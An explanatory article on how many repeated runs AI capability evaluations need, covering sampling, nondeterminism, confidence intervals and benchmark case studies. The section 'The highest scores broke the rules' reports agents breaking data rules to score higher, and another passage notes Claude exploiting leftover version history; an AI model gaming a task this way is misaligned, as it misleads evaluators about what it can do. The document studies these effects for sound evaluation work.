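# Repeated large-sample evaluations of frontier AI models: how many runs a capability finding needs

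## What does it mean to run an evaluation many times?

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a task and applying a rule to decide whether the result is good enough. Developers use evaluations to find out whether a new model improves on the old one, while governments and outside researchers use them to learn what a model can do, including things nobody wants it to do. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most are large language models, which write text one small piece at a time, and their output varies. The same model with the same instructions may repair a piece of software in one attempt and break it in the next. Running an evaluation many times means giving the model the same task repeatedly, with a fresh start each time, and counting how often it succeeds.

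### One run, from the prompt to the score

A task is one question or problem and the rule for scoring the result. A run is one independent instance of a model working on one task from a fresh start. Papers also call a run an attempt, trial, rollout or trajectory.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two runs of the same task side by side. The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects. The model had to add a small feature to Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the component that splits long lists into pages. Both runs used Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download.

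A language model alone only produces text. To work on code it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is a program that gives the model tools, feeds back their output and controls when a run ends. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the request and a description of the tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, here a search through Django's code. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the run ends, and then automated tests check the altered code. A solution on SWE-bench Verified passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The model's own claim of success doesn't affect the score. If an agent that books flights finishes with the words "Your flight has been booked", the scorer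 still checks whether the database holds a reservation.

In the first Django run, the model guessed one file's path and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, and the run failed. In the second run, the model searched the whole directory, looked at more of the surrounding code, found the correct place and passed.

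The two runs used the same model, prompt, scaffold, tools, settings, starting code and tests, which is nearly everything an evaluator controls. Each run began with a new conversation and a fresh working copy of the code, so nothing carried over from the first to the second. The two texts were identical for the first 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and their first commands were different.

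Starting each run fresh takes some care. Anthropic found that in some of its internal evaluations, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's version history, which still contained work from earlier runs. When a run draws on work from earlier ones, the runs are no longer independent, and counting them as separate evidence overstates how much the evaluator has learned.

### Sampling and temperature

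At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the only options are "search" at 60% and "check" at 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks "search".

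Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should in theory make them identical. The two Django runs differed although both used temperature 0. Small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied.

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that doing so can shift the score itself. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The effect can be large in practice. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold.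 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before answering, don't let users set the temperature at all.

### Estimating a success probability

The success probability of a task is the share of runs that would succeed if someone repeated the same setup indefinitely. Nobody can observe it directly. If it is 70%, a single run scores either 1 or 0, which is 0.3 too high or 0.7 too low. Miller writes every score as the long-run mean for that question plus a random part that averages to zero.

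A model's chance of success varies from task to task. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. It might still sometimes fail the 15 it always passed, since a model with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass five times in a row about 59% of the time.

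The natural estimate of a success probability is the average, so seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 70%. But a fair coin lands heads seven or more times in ten tosses about 17% of the time, so seven out of ten is a fairly ordinary result for a model whose true success rate is 50%.

The standard error puts a number on this looseness. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repetitions of the whole study. For results that are either pass or fail, with an observed success rate p over n independent runs, the usual estimate of it is

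$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With seven successes in ten runs, the standard error is 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from 42% to 98%. If many evaluators repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. With 28 successes in 40 runs, the average is still 70%, but quadrupling the number of runs halves the width of the interval, which now runs from 56% to 84%.

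These small numbers illustrate the arithmetic, but the formula is unreliable with so few runs. It rests on an approximation that improves as n grows, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model succeeds in all ten of its runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten runs can't prove that the model never fails.

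### Two meanings of "robust"

When evaluators call a finding robust, they may mean that it recurs when they repeat the same setup. They may also mean that it holds when they change the setup, for example by rewording the prompt, using another scaffold or scoring rule, or raising the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may process or produce in one run. Rabanser and colleagues call the first property "consistency" and the second "robustness". They measured consistency by running each task five times unchanged, and robustness by rephrasing the instructions, injecting faults into the tools and altering data formats.

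A finding can hold up over repeated runs and still fail when the scaffold changes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a large coding model from the French company Mistral, on all 500 tasks ten times with their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent. The ten scores fell between 61.8% and 65.0%, which would make it seem safe to report that Devstral-2 solves more than 60% of the benchmark. Ten more runs with a second scaffold, R2E-Gym, gave scores between 32.2% and 37.0%.

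The comparison between models also depended on the scaffold. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, a lead of two to one. With R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. A thousand more passes with nano-agent would have measured the two-to-one lead more precisely without revealing that it depended on the scaffold.

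### Can it, how often, and is it better?

Evaluators run models to support different claims, and the number of runs they need depends on which claim they want to make.

The weakest claim is that a model can do the task at least once. One success establishes this, provided it is genuine and correctly scored. Failures are much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs will fail twenty times in a row about 36% of the time, so twenty runs can easily miss a rare ability.

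A claim about a rate needs many runs, regardless of the first results. If a model succeeds at a task about half the time, a hundred runs give a 95% interval of about 10 percentage points either way. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "can we do this at all?" from "can we still do this reliably?", and recommends moving tasks used for the first question into a suite for the second as a model improves. The most common measures for these questions are, respectively, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

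Claims that one model beats another usually need the most runs, because both scores are uncertain. With a hundred runs per model on that same task, the interval around the difference between them is about 14 points either way. With only a few runs, the order can reverse. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes three runs of an expense-reimbursement task with partial credit. Qwen scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the last, while Gemini scored 0.10 and 0.70. An evaluator who had made only one of those two runs would have named a clear winner, but a different one depending on the run.

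Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, reports three full runs of the weaker of two models with the Codex harness, which scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A rival agent using the same model scored between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have scored higher if each had been run only once. With the stronger model, each agent's scores varied by at most 4.5 points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator using SWE-bench Verified needs about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement.

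### How one run per task became normal

Most published scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the habit to earlier tests of code generation, in which a model wrote a short program for each problem and researchers reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Most researchers ran the model once on each task and reported the fraction it solved, although the name pass@1 suggests an estimate from repeated sampling. They kept running each task once when the tasks grew into long sessions with tools.

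Researchers often run an evaluation only once, partly because of cost and partly because of a culture of ranking. On the public leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, 47 of the 49 entries are based on one run, and a single run with Claude Opus 4.1 cost as much as 510 dollars. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality in which papers print the top score in bold without testing whether the lead is meaningful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contains a typical case. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, but the runs were not repeated, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

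The convention has some justification, because a benchmark with 500 tasks still involves 500 draws, and good and bad luck partly cancel. How much the total establishes depends on what it is supposed to measure. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces its February 2026 publication NIST AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the test represents.

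If someone draws twenty bent coins from a large sack and tosses each a thousand times, they will know the average rate of heads for those twenty almost exactly. This corresponds to benchmark accuracy. The average for the whole sack corresponds to generalized accuracy, and it remains uncertain no matter how many times they toss the same coins, because another twenty might have had a different average. For this reason, NIST points out, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the same data.

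## Why do identical runs of a model give different results?

Identical runs of a language model differ because the software draws tokens at random, the hardware rounds numbers differently depending on its load, and the tools an agent uses don't always respond in the same way. Any of these can change a word early in a run, and that word then influences what the model writes next.

### One different word

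Two runs of a model soon diverge even when it strongly favors one token at every step. Suppose it always gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. Two runs will choose the same token at a given step about 98% of the time, so by the 35th token there is about a 50% chance that they have diverged.

A language model calculates the probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, including its own, so once two runs differ by one word, the probabilities for every later word differ too. That is how "Let me search" and "Let me check", which mean practically the same thing, led the two Django runs to opposite results.

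Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they split. With nano-agent and the temperatures the models' developers suggest, the median split came at the 5th token for DeepSWE-preview and the 9th for Qwen3-32B. The median was within the first 1% of the run's text, so nearly the whole run came after the split. A split doesn't have to change the result, since many tasks can be solved correctly in several ways.

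### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

A model makes no random draw at temperature 0, so any difference between answers to the same prompt must come from the arithmetic behind the probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

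The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the chip does not cause the order of additions to change, although many people assume it does. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which cores finished first. But the calculation that turns a prompt into probabilities typically doesn't add results this way, and when the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical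 to the last digit.

A server combines requests from different users into a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so it can differ between identical runs. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum into pieces, gives them to several cores and then adds up the partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, and so changes the rounding. The order can also depend on whether the server processes a long conversation all at once or in chunks.

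These differences are tiny, so they change which token the software chooses only when two tokens are almost tied. They depend on the size of the batch, not on what other users wrote. The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers, but a user can't control the rest of the batch.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums in this way, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change makes models run more slowly. On one GPU, the much smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the original. The rewritten matrix multiplication alone lost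 about 20% of its performance. The lab had done little to optimize any of this, so the eventual slowdown may be smaller. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on the remedy for SGLang, another program for serving models.

Evaluators can apply the remedy on servers they run themselves, but on a commercial endpoint only the provider can. Determinism lets an engineer replay a failure exactly, but it does little to help estimate how often the model succeeds, because a thousand identical answers provide no more information about that than one.

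### Tools, timing and scoring

An agent's run also depends on what its tools return. Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation, although they didn't measure them separately. Time limits can cause such variation. If a scaffold stops every command after two minutes, a test suite that takes 119 seconds on an idle machine and 121 on a busy one will finish in one run but not the other. The model then reads a different message and may act differently.

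Evaluators can remove much of this variation by controlling the environment. *SaaS-Bench* restores every application to the same initial state before each task, fixes the software versions and gives all runs the same time limit. Even so, when four models had three attempts at each task, the best of the three scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt.

Scoring can also vary if another language model does the judging. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and work with images, had its judge score the same finished runs three times. GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single result from the average) of 0.95 percentage points across the three scorings. Three full repeats with a different configuration of GPT-5.4, each with a fresh agent, environment and simulated user, gave a standard deviation of 1.21 points. These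 are rough estimates from three results each, but the judge's contribution looks too large to ignore.

### How far benchmark scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation remains after averaging over many tasks. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This took 60,000 runs, 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls.

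Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 21.4% in one pass over the benchmark and 26.4% in another. The table gives the average score and standard deviation for each configuration. The suggested temperature was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
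|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six comparisons. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but some of those increases may be due to chance, because ten scores are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. Temperature 0 did delay the splits. With nano-agent, the median split moved from the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview and from the 9th to the 32nd for Qwen3-32B. This delay makes little difference in a run of thousands of tokens.

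The spread appeared both on Mistral's commercial endpoint, which served Devstral-2, and on GPUs that the researchers controlled, where the other two models ran with vLLM. Batch sizes still change on a private server, presumably because the evaluator's own runs start, wait for tools and finish at different times.

The median standard deviation across the twelve configurations was 1.5 points, or seven to eight tasks out of 500. With that spread, two passes by the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one pass per agent.

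Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference between runs has more time to grow. That is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. Their scaffolds also kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many commercial agents summarize older parts to save space, which could add variation.

### One task, repeated hundreds of times

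A team that gives an agent one job gets one result, with no other tasks to average out the luck. To study this situation, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran coding agents 584 times on a single machine-learning task. The agents had to improve the predictions of a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. In each run, an agent could do up to 40 experiments, training on 100,000 flights from 2005 and checking its progress on 100,000 from 2006. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million other flights from 2006 that the agents never saw.

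The score was the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agents' starting program scored 0.7148.

The first 116 runs covered six scaffolds and a range of open-weight models, with most pairings run three times. For the next 312, the researchers chose three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The last 156 runs used the same three scaffolds with GLM-5.3, a larger model, with 52 runs per scaffold.

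Among the 312 runs, excluding the few that broke the task's rules, the best pairing averaged 0.7456 and the worst 0.7361, a gap of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so a single run typically landed further from its own pairing's average than the best average was from the worst. The scoring can't explain this variation, because retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked.

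Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated that, in a comparison of two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the pairing with the lower long-run average would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pairings. A coin toss would pick the wrong pairing 50% of the time. For differences as small as these, a reliable comparison would take tens of runs per pairing, and in some cases more than a hundred.

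Larger differences were easier to detect, but only in the averages. GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115, so it almost certainly did better on this task. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller Flash model would still have won 28% of the time.

The runs differed partly in their choice of methods. Within a pairing, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their computing budget still carried out the full 40 experiments, but with techniques that needed less computing. The study doesn't establish that more computing would have improved their scores, since an agent may keep going because its search is already going well.

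The researchers also tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007. The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program, and the differences between runs shrank. But the typical standard deviation within a pairing, 0.0060, was still larger than the gap between the best and worst averages, 0.0021.

### The highest scores broke the rules

In ten of the 312 runs, the agents broke the task's rules about data. In five of these, they trained on the 2006 flights, which they were supposed to use only for checking, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. In the other five, they made the prediction for one flight depend on the other flights in the batch being scored, which the rules also forbade, and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Excluding the ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

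None of the ten programs had seen the million flights used for scoring, so they may really have predicted better, but they used data or methods that the task ruled out. Anyone who kept only the top-scoring program would have had one that broke the rules, and would have overestimated what the agents could do within them. The ten runs affected averages much less. Including them widened the gap between the best and worst pairings only from 0.0095 to 0.0098.

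A small sample could easily have missed the rule violations. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the rules in five of its 52 runs, and at that rate three runs would contain no violations about 74% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each finished program used its data and reading every suspicious case, so they could have missed kinds of violation they hadn't thought to look for.

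Keeping the best of several attempts can still work if researchers first reject any that break the rules. When the researchers did this with three attempts and kept the one that did best on the checking data, the median score rose by 0.0081 over a single attempt, almost as much as the gain from switching to the larger model. Three attempts are often enough to get a better program, though far too few to show which agent is better.

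### Do closed frontier models vary as much?

Both of these large studies used open-weight models on programming work, and the second used only one task. Its figure of 0.0107 describes flight-delay programs and has no direct equivalent on another benchmark. The models that matter most to evaluators are often closed, and outsiders can reach them only through the developer's service. The published repeat studies of those models are much smaller.

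Closed models vary from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) has coding agents build web applications over ten successive requests, each extending the code from the last. It ran the closed models three times each. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.684, but *EvoWeb* did not rank one above the other because the gap was within run-to-run variation.

Results on individual tasks can also vary a lot between runs even when the average stays the same. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate the individual parts of a computer interface, ran several small closed models twice on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. If 48 tasks each change in a random direction, the two totals will typically differ by about seven tasks, or 2.5 percentage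 points. The exact match was a coincidence, and a third run would probably have given a different score.

How much a model's results vary between runs depends on the task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Gains from routine engineering, such as switching to a stronger underlying model, appeared in every run, while gains that depended on an insight into the problem varied more, perhaps because Claude found the insight in only some runs.

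On an easy enough task, the variation can disappear. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract information from technical datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 test claims in every repeat. The open-weight model Qwen got the same verdict each time on only 13 of the 25, because of a known fault in how the serving software handled its reasoning mode. With reasoning turned off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24 claims in three repeats.

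MM-ToolSandBox measured a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4, which is close to the typical figure for the open-weight coding agents but comes from only three repeats. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 7.6 points. Three repeats are therefore too few to show whether closed frontier models vary less than the open-weight ones or several times more.

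## How much can ten, a hundred or a thousand runs of one task establish?

Ten runs of one task can prove that a model can do it, but may leave its success rate uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. A hundred runs narrow this to about 10 points and a thousand to about 3. If every run fails, an evaluator can rule out success rates above roughly 26% after ten runs, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand, but can never rule out that the model would eventually succeed.

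### How precision grows with the number of runs

Repeated runs of one task are like tosses of a biased coin with an unknown probability of heads, p. The questions in a benchmark, however, differ in difficulty, so each has its own p.

A run scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its squared distance from p is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second. The variance of a single run is the probability-weighted average of these, p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing the total score by n divides its variance by n², so the average score of n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

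The table assumes that half the runs succeed, which is where the standard error is largest. The last column assumes instead that none do.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval for the success rate | 95% interval around a difference between two models | Upper limit if no run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 24% to 76% | ±44 points | 26% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | ±14 points | 3.0% |
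| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% | ±4.4 points | 0.30% |

For a success rate near 50%, going from ten runs to a hundred reduces the standard error by almost 11 percentage points, while the next 900 runs reduce it by only 3.4. Estimating that rate to within 5 points either way with 95% confidence takes about 385 runs, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 9,600.

### Three completions, then six

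Evaluations of long tasks rarely come near those numbers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had finished all 32 steps in six of ten runs.

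With so few runs, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average is unreliable, partly because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains every success rate p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p. For example, if the early checkpoint's true rate were 10.8%, the standard error over ten runs would be 9.8 points, and the observed 30% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors too high. So 10.8% is the lower end of the interval. Solving for both ends gives

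$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The center of the interval is the rate the evaluator would get by adding about two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls it toward 50%. The pull is strong with ten runs and negligible with a thousand.

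The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for the early checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one, so the two overlap from 31% to 60%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as six and three, in either direction, would happen 37% of the time. This figure is the p-value, and researchers conventionally want it below 5% before calling a difference significant. The completions alone therefore don't show that the newer checkpoint is better.

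These results don't show that the two checkpoints are equal either. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is cautious with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian calculation. It first treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each model, then updates on the results. For three and six successes out of ten, it gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. If both checkpoints had succeeded at the same rates over 30 runs each, with 9 and 18 successes, the p-value from Fisher's test would have dropped to about 4%. AISI would have needed nearly 50 runs per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with that test.

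AISI called the newer checkpoint's results stronger partly because that checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. The earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

### What the number of steps adds

If AISI counts only completions, a run that gets through 31 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" is a failure, and so is a run that gets through three. In April, eight other models in AISI's comparison never completed the task, so the completion count couldn't separate them, but the average number of steps could. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, score each run on this task by the share of steps it completed.

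Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of these. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview seems to have often got stuck at about the same depth as the older model but sometimes got past it, although checking this would require data from the individual runs.

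Counting steps gets more information out of each run, but ten runs of 32 steps are still ten observations, not 320, because the steps form a chain and a model that gets stuck at one may never attempt the rest. Even if all seven unfinished runs had stopped at the same point, the standard error of Mythos Preview's average would have been about 2.2 steps, and any spread in where they stopped would have made it larger.

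AISI's charts show each model's average with a shaded band from its lowest run to its highest. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as runs accumulate, this band can only widen or stay the same. In the April chart, the number of runs ranged from 5 to 15 depending on the model and token budget, so the widths of the bands aren't comparable. AISI published the newer checkpoint's average only as a curve. A proper test of whether the newer checkpoint gets further than the earlier one would use the step counts of all twenty runs.

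Partial progress can also show why a model failed. The early checkpoint failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Its failure was therefore little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

### When every run fails

Opus 4.6 also had ten runs at "The Last Ones" and finished none. Its observed success rate is 0%, but its true rate could be well above that. If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

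$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For ten runs, the exact limit is 26%. A model that completes the attack a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such evaluations. AISI uses five runs per task for much of its other cyber testing, and five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

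Opus 4.6's true completion rate might therefore be close to Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten runs and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten, a difference for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. AISI could correctly report that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, but these results don't establish that it finishes more often than Opus 4.6.

When every run fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it shrinks faster than the standard error. A hundred failures bring it down to 3% and a thousand to 0.3%. How low it has to be depends on how many attempts a user could make. Someone who makes a thousand attempts at a task with a true success rate of 0.3% has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so even a thousand failures in testing might not be reassuring.

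One success shows that the model can do the task, once the evaluator has ruled out a faulty scorer or a shortcut. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme shortcut in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs on OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, and wrote a small script that repeated them without using any information from the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. The benchmark scored each of the script's successes correctly, but none of them showed any ability to use a computer. On a benchmark that changed the data, the appearance and the starting screen from run to run, the same kind of script scored 6.9%.

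The more runs there are, the more important it is to check a lone success. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes one failed run in a thousand. If a model can't do the task at all, ten runs will produce at least one false success about 1% of the time, and a thousand runs will do so about 63% of the time.

### The dispute over small samples

Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that evaluators should publish error bars, but they disagree about how to calculate them. Miller recommends the usual interval, which relies on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluations are getting too small for this method. A hard, specialized test may have only tens of questions, because experts have to write and check each one.

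One simulation study measured how often different 95% intervals contain the true success rate. It drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 data points. It repeated this procedure, which produced 80,000 sets, five times. With 100 data points, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with smaller samples. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

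Much of the shortfall comes from results of 0% and 100%, where the usual interval has no width and so misses the true rate. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, gives an example with 180 identical outcomes out of 180. The usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 97.9% to 100%. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, every possible count of successes was equally likely. With ten data points, two of the eleven possible counts are all failures or all successes, so the usual interval could contain the true rate at most 82% of the time. With a hundred, those two counts are among 101, which accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 missing percentage points.

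The usual interval is most misleading when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. In the middle of the scale, it is more often misplaced than too narrow. For three successes in ten, it runs from 2% to 58%, which is wider than the Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. For one success in ten, it runs from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative success rates. In real data from a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that some intervals extended past 0% or 100% and others had no width.

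The sources largely agree about large samples. Miller says that the theorem applies to evaluations with a large number of questions, and his examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval is normally good enough when its assumptions hold. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a usual interval of 84.3% to 91.7% for a score of 88%, and a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. Those widths correspond to a sample of about 300. The remaining disagreement is about which method evaluators should use by default. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size at which the usual interval becomes safe, and argue that evaluators may as well always use a method that works at any size, since it takes no more effort. Their argument is stronger for repeated runs of one task, because samples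 are small and results of 0% or 100% are common.

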